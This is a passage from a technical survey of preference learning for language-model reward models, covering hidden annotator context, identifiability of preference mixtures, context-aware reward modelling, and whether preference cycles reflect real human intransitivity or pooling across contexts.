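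$$\Phi\left(\frac{\hat\mu(a) - \hat\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\hat s(a)^2 + \hat s(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. This is Thurstone's model with a separate amount of fluctuation for each response. The other version gives a probability to each of several fixed utility levels.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained reward models on the pooled helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF without labeling which was which, so the objective became a hidden context. They then counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers.

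| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Utility levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Utility levels, scored by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution, a pessimistic rule that penalises answers on which the two objectives disagree. Learning a distribution without this rule gave 32.1%, worse than the standard model's 25.1%. The rule improved the version with normal distributions less, from 30.5% to 20.3%.

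The distributions also helped detect hidden context. In the normal version, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in utility when the data covered only helpfulness, 77% when they covered only harmlessness, and 53% when they covered both. Such a drop could show a developer that the input lacked something important. One weakness is that the method treats the utilities of the two responses as independent, whereas a single hidden fact, such as the reader's expertise, usually affects both.

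### Recovering the contexts from anonymous votes

A more ambitious approach is to infer the hidden contexts from the votes and estimate separate utilities for each. Anonymous votes often don't contain enough information to do this. The 42.5% vote for the plain answer could come from equal numbers of novices and experts, with an average margin of −0.5. It could also come from a uniform population with a margin of −0.30. Or 20% of people could have a margin of 10 in favour of the plain answer and the other 80% a margin of −0.94, which makes the average margin 1.25. More votes would measure the 42.5% more precisely, but they wouldn't distinguish between these populations.

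For this reason, no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can recover the order of average utilities in every population. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for people who always choose the response they like better, and Shirali and colleagues prove it for any preference probability that varies continuously with the margin.

Adding more responses does not always help. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) gives a counterexample in which half of the people weigh the features of a response one way and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. Their votes cancel on every pair, so however strongly the two groups disagree, each comparison splits 50–50, as it would if everyone tossed a coin.

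Exact opposites are a special case, though. In *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that a mixture of two types of people, who each follow a Bradley-Terry model over the same five or more responses, is **generically identifiable**. This means that, except on a set of measure zero, the exact pooled probabilities determine both types' utilities and the share of each type. A line in a plane is such a set, since a randomly chosen point has no chance of landing on it. The probabilities leave open only which type to call the first.

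Counting equations and unknowns suggests why the theorem needs five responses. With $n$ responses there are $n(n-1)/2$ pair probabilities, each giving one equation. Each of the two types has $n-1$ free utilities, and the share of the first type is one more unknown, for a total of $2n-1$. Four responses give six equations for seven unknowns, and five give ten equations for nine. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues rewrite them as polynomials. They use algebraic geometry to prove that almost every case has the same number of solutions as one suitable numerical case, which they check by computer. They then extend the result to more responses by induction.

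When these conditions hold, the average utilities follow from the types' utilities and shares. This does not contradict the impossibility results, which concern methods that must work for every population. But the conditions are demanding. The theorem covers only populations with exactly two types and leaves larger numbers open. People must also have compared all ten pairs in the same recorded context, while reward-model data often contain one pair per prompt. Finally, the theorem assumes exact probabilities. Near the exceptional cases, quite different utilities can produce almost identical votes, so telling them apart could take an enormous number of votes.

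### What richer feedback adds

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) distinguishes people who waver, people who steadily disagree with one another, and people who have no preference but must choose an answer. Asking the same person more than once helps tell these groups apart, while anonymous votes give only the net result. The 42.5% for the plain answer could arise if 85% of people had no preference and chose at random while the other 15% all wanted the technical answer.

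In the sky example, two randomly chosen readers disagree 48.9% of the time. A reader who answers the same question twice, independently, contradicts herself 30.2% of the time on average. The gap of 18.7 percentage points is twice the variance across readers in the chance of choosing the plain answer. If every reader had the same chance of choosing it, both figures would be 48.9%.

Researchers can learn how many people lack a preference by letting them abstain, but not by collecting repeated votes. Saravanan and colleagues prove that fully accounting for the three sources requires both kinds of data. They tested the theory only on synthetic data built to match its assumptions. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make their disagreements with others look more lasting than they are.

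Two votes by the same person can also improve an estimate of average utility. Let $\bar m$ be the average margin and $V$ the variance of the margin from person to person. Shirali and colleagues approximate the pooled preference by

$$\sigma(\bar m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar m)\,V,$$

where $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of $\sigma$. The usual method keeps only the first term. In the sky example, $\bar m$ is −0.5 and $V$ is 2.25, so the first term gives 37.8% and both terms together give 44.2%. The true figure is 42.5%. Anonymous votes give no reliable estimate of $V$, but pairs of votes by the same person do.

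If a developer can get a vote from every type of person on each comparison, the average margin follows exactly. Suppose one novice and one expert judge the same pair independently, and we keep only the cases where they agree. The odds that both chose the plain answer are

$$\frac{\sigma(1)\,\sigma(-2)}{\sigma(-1)\,\sigma(2)} = e^{1-2} = e^{-1}.$$

The log-odds are the sum of the two margins, −1, and half of that is the average margin, −0.5. The two readers agree in only 32% of cases, so this method wastes most of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly on such votes and reliably finds the right answer must discard every disagreement. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their outputs uses all the votes but requires more computing and storage.

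The agreement method was tested on a relabelled version of HH-RLHF with three simulated annotator types, which preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The resulting reward model agreed with the average utility on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for one trained on anonymous votes. The improvement is modest, and the method had the advantage of a label from every type on every pair.

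Chidambaram and colleagues note that enough varied votes from one person can determine that person's utility function. But the number needed grows with the number of features, so it would be very large for a typical reward model. They recommend asking people to choose the best of three responses instead of two, drawing on a theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in economics in 2012. If utilities are linear in the features, one choice among three per person is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights in the population. The result also requires that the features vary sufficiently and are unrelated to people's preferences, and that the distribution does not have extremely heavy tails.

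Offering a third option can reveal opposing preferences that cancel out in pairwise comparisons. Suppose half of the readers give short, medium and long answers utilities of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if readers chose at random. When all three answers are available, however, random choice would select the medium one a third of the time, while these readers choose it only 12% of the time because neither group gives it the highest utility.

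This is harder in practice. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per person. Their algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each person is to belong to each type and retraining one language model per type. With two-way choices, the best of these models predicted the preferences of the two opposite personalities with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy. With three-way choices, accuracy rose to 58.4% for both. Models trained with the true types known reached 76.0% and 77.3%, so switching to three-way choices closed well under half of the gap between the two-way results and those with known types.

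The theorem also relies on the exact formula for choices among three options, and therefore on Luce's choice axiom. If people pass over the medium answer for some other reason, such as its resemblance to one of the others, the analyst could wrongly conclude that the population has opposing tastes.

### Stating the context

A distribution of utilities can show that people disagree, but not which response suits the current user. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao et al., 2024) therefore proposes putting the missing context into words and giving it to the reward model along with the prompt. The paper treats a prompt as an incomplete statement of what the user wants. For instance, the best answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. Such gaps may be one reason annotators agree on only about 65% of comparisons in some datasets.

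They justify the proposal with a bound on the error of a predicted margin. For a given prompt, let $p_z$ be the true probability of context $z$, and $m_z$ the true margin between two responses in that context. Let $\hat p_z$ and $\hat m_z$ be the estimates. Pitis and colleagues take the average margin over contexts as the target, so the error is

$$\sum_z p_z m_z - \sum_z \hat p_z \hat m_z .$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_z p_z \hat m_z$ splits it into two parts:

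$$\sum_z p_z\,(m_z - \hat m_z) \;+\; \sum_z (p_z - \hat p_z)\,\hat m_z .$$

The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes of its terms. The absolute error is therefore at most

$$\underbrace{\sum_z p_z\,|m_z - \hat m_z|}_{\text{prediction given the context}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_z |p_z - \hat p_z|\,|\hat m_z|}_{\text{inference of the context}} .$$

Suppose a reward model estimates the margins in the sky example as 0.8 for novices and −1.8 for experts, and assumes that 70% of readers are novices when the true share is 50%. Its average margin is 0.02, but with the true share it would be −0.5, so the error is 0.52. The bound is 0.72, with 0.2 from prediction and 0.52 from inference. Most of it comes from the wrong share of novices, so recording readers' expertise would help more than collecting further votes from known novices and experts.

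If one context applies and the model guesses a single context, the inference part is the difference between the model's predicted margins in those two contexts. Mistaking a novice for an expert produces an error of 3 even if both margins are right. There is no such error when the model confuses two contexts in which people want the same thing.

The bound holds for any way of dividing up contexts, so it doesn't show that stating the context will reduce the total error. With no added context, all the error is in prediction. If the context is "the preferred response is the second one", prediction is trivial and all the difficulty is in inferring the context. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off between these extremes is smooth and that useful contexts lie in the middle, where one description determines the preference in many comparisons.

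The proposal also depends on whether reward models use a stated context. To test this, Pitis and colleagues built the Reasonable Preference Reversal datasets, with more than 20,000 comparisons generated by GPT-4 Turbo. Each prompt comes with two responses and two contexts, and each context favors a different response. In one example, a student asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better response covers vitamins and history if the essay is for a nutrition class, and sales if it is for a business competition.

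The context is either a one-sentence criterion or a longer scenario. A model that ignores the context should be right half the time, because each response is correct in one of the two contexts. In a blind check of 100 samples from each version, people agreed with the labels 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios. The table gives accuracy on the test prompts.

| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
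|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after training on reversals | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |

Training made a small reward model better at this task than much larger general models. However, the training and test data came from the same generator, and Pitis and colleagues deliberately made the preferences easy to judge once the context was known. On a separate dataset whose contexts came from other researchers, the trained model scored 78.7%, compared with 67.9% before training and 68.7% for the largest Llama model. Part of the improvement therefore carried over, though accuracy was far below 96%.

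Models also ignored the context when it conflicted with their usual judgment. In one test, the context was a request for bad examples, with an instruction to rate poor responses highly. A model that followed the instruction would disagree with most of the human votes from Chatbot Arena. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct agreed with 69.8% of them, the model trained on reversals with 51.8% and GPT-4 Turbo with 39.3%. These models date from 2024 or earlier and are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

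Inferring the right context may be a more lasting problem. On ordinary Chatbot Arena votes, the trained model predicted the user's choice 77.2% of the time with no added context. When GPT-4 wrote a plausible context after reading the prompt and both responses, accuracy rose only to 78.1%. When GPT-4 had also seen which response the user chose, it rose to 90.9%. The last figure is too high, since a context written with knowledge of the choice can reveal it. Still, the small gain without that knowledge suggests that the prompt and responses often don't contain enough information to infer what the user had in mind.

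A user's past choices can supply some of the missing context. Pitis and colleagues wrote five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label comparisons as each user would. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo a few of a user's choices, asked it to infer the profile, and passed the inferred profile to the trained reward model. Averaged over the five users, accuracy on new prompts was 52.8% without a profile, 63.7% with one inferred from 2 choices, 69.6% from 8 and 76.2% from 32. The true profile gave 80.3%, so inferring the profile from 32 choices achieved about 85% of the improvement that the true profile gave.

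The gain varied widely between users. For one user, accuracy rose from 31.3% to 76.4% with 32 choices, because the reward model's default assumptions were nearly the reverse of that user's tastes. For another, it rose only from 53.0% to 60.5%, and even the true profile gave just 67.2%. Real users would probably be harder to predict, because these simulated users had preferences that fit into a short written description, and the same language model both labelled the comparisons and inferred the profiles.

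## Cycles that disappear when the context is fixed

No single utility can represent a cycle of preferences, so several research groups have proposed replacing utilities with models that allow cycles. Whether this is necessary depends on how the cycle arose, which can happen in three distinct ways.

### Three kinds of cycle

In a **cross-context cycle**, each preference comes from a different context. Suppose a child preferred a story about the blue sky to a plain answer, a novice preferred the plain answer to a technical one, and an expert preferred the technical answer to the story. These votes form a cycle only if we ignore who cast them. Each reader compared just one pair of answers, so no reader's own preferences are cyclic, and a conditional Bradley-Terry model can fit the votes with one margin per reader.

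In a **pooled cycle**, each context has its own consistent order of the three responses, but the votes form a cycle when added across contexts.

A **within-context cycle** remains even when the context is fixed. For example, a reader might pick the more accurate of two answers if they differ by at least two errors, and the shorter one otherwise. Answer A has no errors and 300 words, B has one error and 200 words, and C has two errors and 100 words. She prefers B to A and C to B because they are shorter, but A to C because it is more accurate.

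### A pooled cycle in numbers

This example has three equally likely contexts. In each, the best response has utility 4, the middle one 2 and the worst 0, but the order of the responses differs between contexts. The table gives the resulting preference probabilities.

| Context | Order | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | 88.1% | 88.1% | 1.8% | 0 |
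| Second | B, C, A | 1.8% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 0 |
| Third | C, A, B | 88.1% | 1.8% | 88.1% | 0 |
| Pooled | none | 59.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 1.13 |

Each pooled preference has log-odds of 0.377, so the sum around the cycle is 1.13 instead of the zero that Bradley-Terry requires. Every response has the same Borda count, so a fit to the pooled votes gives all three the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair. If the data include the context, the conditional model fits exactly. In the first context, for example, the log-odds are 2, 2 and −4, which sum to zero.

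Each response has an average utility of 2, so the average utilities don't cycle. A's margins over B are 2, −4 and 2, which average zero. But strong preferences count for less in pooled votes than in average margins, as with the novices and experts, so the two moderate preferences outweigh the strong one in the pooled vote.

For the same reason, the cycle depends on how decisive people are. If all the utilities were a tenth as large, each pooled preference would be 50.03%, and nobody would notice a cycle. If people always chose the response with the higher utility, each pooled preference would be two thirds. That case is Condorcet's paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle although every voter is consistent. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), Ramon Llull described the problem in his thirteenth-century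 writings on church elections. Condorcet formalised it in 1785, and Kenneth May extended it to probabilistic preferences in 1954.

A pooled cycle also requires a fairly even mixture of contexts. In this example, the cycle disappears once any one context makes up more than 44% of the votes.

But the disappearance of a cycle does not show that the model fits. Suppose we learn enough about the readers to exclude the third context, leaving an even mix of the first two. B now beats A 55% of the time, A beats C 55%, and B beats C 88%, which gives the consistent ranking B, A, C. Yet the Bradley-Terry fit is worse, because the log-odds around the triangle sum to 1.59, further from zero than before.

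The strength of a pooled cycle is limited. In any single ranking, at most two of the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A" are true. A Bradley-Terry judge chooses as if she drew a ranking at random for each vote, so her three probabilities sum to less than 2, and so does any average over such judges. In the example, the sum is 1.78. For the three players earlier who each beat the next 90% of the time, it is 2.7, so no mixture of consistent contexts can explain their results. The limit assumes the same mix of contexts for every pair, so it does not apply to a cross-context cycle, where all three probabilities can be 100%.

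### When the cycle stays

If a cycle occurs within one context $x$, no utility $r(x, y)$ can represent it. For the reader who counts errors, the utility would have to satisfy $r(x,B) > r(x,A)$, $r(x,C) > r(x,B)$ and $r(x,A) > r(x,C)$. No assignment of numbers satisfies all three, so a larger neural network or more data would not help. To represent her choices, the utility would also need to depend on the opposing response, which the conditional model excludes.

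A preference cycle may disappear if a reward model's internal features don't distinguish the responses. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider three responses where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. If the features are the same for A and C, the model must give them the same utility. A beats B two thirds of the time and C beats B one third of the time, so the merged pair ties with B and the cycle disappears. Finer features would separate all three responses and reveal the cycle, but the best fit would still give them equal utilities.

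Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from merging responses that people treat differently, and the other from preferences that no utility can represent. Finer features reduce the loss from merging but can increase the loss from cycles. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

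However, cycles alone can't explain that pattern. A model with finer features can reproduce any utility that a coarser one allows, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough final layer, its lowest possible loss can't be higher than the coarser model's. The rise in loss must come partly from limited data or from how the models were trained. Their theory pools annotators who each follow a Bradley-Terry model, so its cycles come from the pooling. Recording what distinguishes the annotators would remove those cycles.

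### Models that allow cycles

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace each response's utility with an embedding, a list of numbers. Their general preference model computes the log-odds from two embeddings, using a formula that changes sign when the responses swap places. In the simplest version, each response $y$ is a point on a circle at angle $\theta_y$, and

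$$\text{log-odds of } y \text{ over } y' = \lambda(x)\,\sin(\theta_{y'} - \theta_y).$$

The factor $\lambda(x)$ and the angles both depend on the prompt, and $\lambda(x)$ sets how strong the preferences are. If A, B and C lie 120 degrees apart, each beats the next with log-odds of $0.866\lambda$, and a $\lambda$ of about 0.44 reproduces the 59.3% cycle above. If all the points lie close together, the sine is nearly proportional to the difference in angle, and the model behaves almost like Bradley-Terry.

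Longer embeddings sum several such terms. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough terms, the formula can reproduce any table of log-odds. The model still processes each response only once, whereas a network that takes two responses together as input must run once for every pair.

The general preference model has trouble representing a response that beats every member of a cycle. For a response D to beat the cycle's members A, B and C, its scores against all three must be positive. But if A, B and C are 120 degrees apart on a single circle, those scores always sum to zero. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer embeddings can represent some such cases. They also argue that no fixed length is enough for every cycle, although their proof considers only one way of arranging the cycle's members.

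Their remedy is a hybrid model that adds an ordinary utility difference to the cyclic score:

$$\text{log-odds of } y \text{ over } y' = r(x,y) - r(x,y') + s(y, y' \mid x),$$

where $s$ is the general preference model's score. Since $s$ is bounded, D can beat the whole cycle if its utility is high enough.

Xing uses the same kind of split to describe data. Any table of log-odds is the sum of a part that comes from utilities and a cyclic part that no utility can represent. With three responses and equal weights, the cyclic part on each link is a third of the sum of the log-odds around the triangle. In the pooled example above, the log-odds are entirely cyclic. In the earlier example with preferences of 70%, 70% and 75%, the cyclic part is only 0.20 per link, which is too small to create a cycle.

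The hybrid model's cyclic part is harder to interpret. The split is unique only if the cyclic score averages to zero over the responses, and the theory guarantees this by assuming that the embeddings average to zero. In a trained model, Huang and colleagues found that the embeddings averaged about (0.13, −0.51). The cyclic part had probably absorbed some of the ordinary ranking, so its size doesn't measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

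### What the reported gains show

Zhang and colleagues tested their model on cycles they built from UltraFeedback's ratings of instruction-following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. It predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while four Bradley-Terry reward models predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. Any ranking of three responses in a cycle gets at most two of the three pairs right, so the highest score a Bradley-Terry model could get was 66.7%. Three of the four came close to that, although the paper compares their scores with random guessing.

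More importantly, these are cross-context cycles. The researchers labelled A better than B because it was more honest, and B better than C because it was more helpful, without telling the model which criterion applied. Each criterion ranks the responses consistently, so if $x$ included the criterion, the ratings would serve as a utility that orders every pair correctly. Huang and colleagues built their cycles the same way, then added a fourth response that was best on all the criteria. Their hybrid learned these preferences faster than the general preference model and reached higher accuracy, so it represents a mixture of ranked and cyclic preferences better. The experiment doesn't show that people have cyclic preferences when the criterion is fixed.

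Zhang and colleagues also give two examples meant to show that cycles occur without a change of criteria. In one, three answers describe an arts centre in Mississippi. They say that A is more accurate than B, that "some evaluators" would prefer B to C because B discusses the right institution, and that "others" would prefer C to A because C is more thorough. This is at best a pooled cycle, since no one person holds all three preferences. The paper's own ratings don't form a cycle either, because C is rated above B on three of the four criteria, and above A on two, below A on one and equal to A on one.

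Gains on ordinary benchmarks could be more persuasive. RewardBench and RewardBench 2 measure how often a reward model prefers the response the benchmark labels as better. The table gives average scores at each method's best embedding length.

| Test and base model | Source | Bradley-Terry | General preference | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | Zhang and colleagues | 74.9 | 82.3 | not tested |
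| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | Huang and colleagues | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | Huang and colleagues | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 8B | Huang and colleagues | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

The largest gain, 7.4 points, shrank to 1.2 when Huang and colleagues retrained the models. Most of the drop came from the Bradley-Terry model, which scored 4.9 points higher after retraining, so much of the original gain seems to have come from a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues themselves reported a gain of only 1.3 points on RewardBench for Llama 8B.

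The hybrid's gains are also not much larger than the effect of minor design choices. On Llama 8B, it beat Bradley-Terry by 0.85 points. In a version with longer embeddings, dropping the unit-length rule for embeddings raised the score by 0.58. There is also little reason to expect cycles in these benchmarks, since they designate correct answers. A richer final layer might help a network for reasons unrelated to cycles.

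Results from training language models are mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model for three rounds with their own method and a 2-billion-parameter preference model. It won 48.3% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 44.2% for the Bradley-Terry version. But its answers were longer, and after a correction for length it scored 37.7% and the Bradley-Terry version 42.2%.

Huang and colleagues trained a language model with their hybrid, emphasising the utility part at first and gradually giving the cyclic part more weight. The model won 46.8% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 42.1% with the general preference model and 40.9% with Bradley-Terry. In a separate test on AlpacaEval, this schedule scored 41.9%, compared with 40.6% for constant weights and 38.7% for the reverse schedule. This suggests that the utility part is more useful early in training, but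 doesn't settle whether the cyclic part reflects real cycles.

### Are cycles real features of preference?

Supporters of these models usually treat cycles as part of what people want. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that cycles appear in human judgments and rule out any scalar utility. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, say that it is hard to capture the "cyclic, intransitive, and diverse nature of human preferences" with utilities. Their model takes the context as an input and still allows cycles within a single context.

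Diverse preferences are a different problem from cyclic ones, though, and may need only a separate utility for each kind of person. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, say that human preferences form cycles because different attributes dominate different comparisons. If the instructions or the reader's purpose changed which attribute mattered, recording them would remove the cycle. If the two responses themselves changed it, as with the reader who counts errors, the cycle would remain.

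The choice matters because a cycle has no best response. Methods that accept cycles usually look for a Nash equilibrium instead, which is a mix of responses that no other mix beats more than half of the time. In the pooled example, the equilibrium gives each response a third of the time, for an average utility of 2. A system that knew the context could always give the best response and achieve 4. A system that treated the pooled cycle as real would therefore randomise when it would do better to ask the user a question.

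But a developer can't always ask about the context. If a system must answer without knowing it, the pooled preferences do describe the people it serves, and 59% of them would prefer some other response to whichever one it gives. The equilibrium is then a defensible compromise, although a developer who cares about average utility would be equally satisfied with any of the three responses.

### How often cycles occur

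A count of cycles means little without a comparison to chance. A judge who tosses a coin for each pair produces a cycle in 25% of triples. A judge whose choices follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly also produces cycles. With the pork-roast preferences of 64%, 64% and 76%, one vote on each pair forms a cycle 20% of the time. Larger groups have more chances to contain a cycle, so a coin-tossing judge produces at least one in 62.5% of groups of four. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) measured the share of randomly sampled groups without a cycle and found that, for language models, this share typically fell as the groups got larger.

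Some of the cycles in language models' judgments may come from the order of presentation. Suppose a judge considers three answers equally good but has a position bias of 0.3 in log-odds towards whichever comes first. If A comes first against B, B first against C, and C first against A, the first answer in each pair wins 57% of the time. This is a cross-context cycle in which only the layout changes. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found inconsistent judgments on individual instructions and identified position bias as a key factor. For stronger judges, showing every pair in both orders reduced the inconsistency more than randomising the order did. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) also varied the order when testing Llama 3 models' judgments for cycles.

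Chawla and colleagues came closest to holding the context fixed. They gave seven open-weight language models four sets of 50 items and asked them to compare every pair within each set. The models judged which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers asked about each pair repeatedly, using four wordings and both orders.

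The researchers then measured how far the answers violated strong stochastic transitivity, and compared the result with simulations in which the probability of each choice depended only on the gap between two items' scores. In nearly all of the 28 combinations of model and question, sampling noise couldn't explain the violations. When they fixed the wording and the order, the violations remained statistically significant in every combination. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

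This is good evidence that one utility per item is not enough for these models, even within a fixed prompt. It is weaker evidence of cycles, since preferences can violate strong stochastic transitivity and still have a consistent order. For example, if A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time, the ranking is still A, B, C. The test also assumes that the noise has the same shape for every item. Noise that varies in shape can produce cycles on a single scale, as in the earlier example of three responses with different spreads of ratings.

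Chawla and colleagues propose that each model contains several consistent orderings and uses one of them for each answer. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with some chance of answering at random. On held-out pairs, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

The mixture doesn't explain all the violations. In 9 of the 28 combinations it found essentially one ordering, yet the violations there were also significant. The researchers also acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several orderings, and that nothing outside the votes confirms the orderings they found. Multiple value systems can't explain the violations on factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 14B's results look like confusion about one city, Denver, which ranked third among the 50 cities in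 two of the model's orderings and 41st in the main one. Of the triples that included Denver, 13.8% violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% overall.

If a language model does draw an ordering at random for each answer, a researcher would regard the resulting cycle as pooled, but a reward modeller would regard it as within-context, because the prompt is the same each time and nothing in $x$ distinguishes the orderings. A written chain of reasoning might reveal which ordering the model used, and Chawla and colleagues suggest analysing such text as an independent check.

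The study's human data show pooling more directly, with votes on the moral dilemmas splitting into three groups. The largest, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. Another 26% protected doctors, executives and other high-status people, and the remaining 15% fit neither pattern. These votes came from many people, so they can't show whether any one person's preferences cycle.

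People with consistent preferences can also produce a majority cycle by chance. If three people each rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) produce a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) studies this probability for any number of labellers and responses, including cases where some rankings are more likely than others. It also cites a cycle found in real data.

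The language-model papers mostly cite Amos Tversky's psychology paper *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) for cycles within one person. Chawla and colleagues list it under multi-dimensional comparison, in which people weigh several attributes. If the weights depend on the pair, as they do for the reader who counts errors, the cycle occurs within a single context. The preference datasets described here don't measure how common such cycles are when people judge free-form text.

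### An experiment to separate the kinds

The first step would be to collect votes on all three pairs under the same mix of people, purposes and instructions, showing each pair in both orders. If the cycle disappears, it came from comparing different pairs in different contexts. If it remains and the three win probabilities around the cycle sum to more than 2, no mixture of consistent orderings can explain it.

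When the sum is below 2, the researcher needs repeated votes from one judge in a single context, with the same stated reader, purpose and criterion for all three pairs. If a utility exists, the log-odds around the triangle should sum to zero. Detecting a cycle as weak as the 59.3% one with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 76 votes per pair. These are easy to collect from a language model that keeps no memory between calls, but a person would remember their earlier answers.

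With people, it would be better to use many triples and repeat each only once. Under Bradley-Terry, the two directions of a cycle are equally likely, so when a person's votes on a triple form a cycle both times, the directions should match half the time. For the reader who counts errors, they would match every time. In the pooled example, they would match 63% of the time if each vote came from a new person, but only 50% if the same person judged both rounds in one context.

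This design needs a lot of data when cycles are weak, because most triples don't form a circle in both rounds. Detecting a match rate of 63% would take roughly 1,500 triples, or 9,000 votes. A match rate slightly above half could also reflect a milder misfit, since the 70%, 70% and 75% preferences would give 54% without any real cycle. The two rounds would also have to be far enough apart for people to judge the answers afresh, because someone who repeats remembered choices would appear to have a stable cycle.

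## How much may count as context

A context-dependent utility can account for a cycle of preferences if the three comparisons took place in different contexts, and the comparisons nearly always differ in some way. They happened at different times, in a different order and, unavoidably, between different pairs of responses. If every such difference may count as context, no cycle can ever be evidence against a context-dependent utility. The formula of the conditional model does not restrict what $x$ may include, so the limit has to come from outside the formula.

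### The argument for explaining cycles away

Philosophers have argued about this limit since the early 1990s, often using an example by John Broome, which Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, retells. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle, yet they make sense. A defence of Maurice has four steps:

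1. His three choices come from different contexts.
2. The difference between the contexts gives him a reason to rank the options differently.
3. People owe a consistent ranking only within a context.
4. So Maurice is not inconsistent.

Any two choices differ in something, so it is easy to grant that his contexts differ. But that claim rules nothing out unless "context" means something narrower than "anything that differs".

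The argument depends mainly on the claim that the difference gives Maurice a reason. Fear of cowardice is a plausible reason, but Filipović describes an investor, Herb, who has no similar reason. Herb wants only the highest return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but he prefers Volkswagen to Fiat because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. His choices have the same structure as Maurice's, but his feelings about the pairing don't affect the return.

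Whether preferences must be consistent across contexts also depends on that reason. If two prompts differ only by a comma, someone who prefers A to B under one and B to A under the other seems inconsistent. A ranking should carry over between contexts unless something relevant has changed.

Even if Maurice is consistent, his preferences can cost him money. Suppose he is at home and pays a little to go mountaineering instead, then a little more to swap that for Rome, and more again to swap Rome for home. He has paid three times to end where he began. Maurice can reply that he has gained something, since he is now at home because he turned down Rome, not because he shied away from the mountains. Describing home this way explains each payment, but another offer of mountaineering starts the cycle again, and he keeps losing money.

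In *Context-Dependent Choice with Nonlinear and Nontransitive Preferences*, LaValle and Fishburn (1988) argue that a theory of rational choice should not exclude cyclic preferences, because intelligent people have good reasons for them in many settings. They also show that transitive preferences guarantee the same result whether a person chooses from all the options at once or first chooses a subset and then an option within it. Without transitivity, the two results can differ radically.

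### A utility that fits any preferences

If the pair being compared may be part of the context, a conditional utility can fit any preferences whatever. Let $p_x(y, y')$ be the probability that $y$ beats $y'$ in context $x$, which may be any number strictly between 0 and 1. Define an enlarged context $z = (x, \{y, y'\})$ that includes the pair, and set

$$r(z, y) = \tfrac{1}{2} \log \frac{p_x(y, y')}{1 - p_x(y, y')}, \qquad r(z, y') = -r(z, y).$$

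The margin between $y$ and $y'$ then equals the log-odds, so applying $\sigma$ gives back $p_x(y, y')$. No other comparison takes place in $z$, so nothing else constrains these two utilities. The same construction works for every pair, which proves the result.

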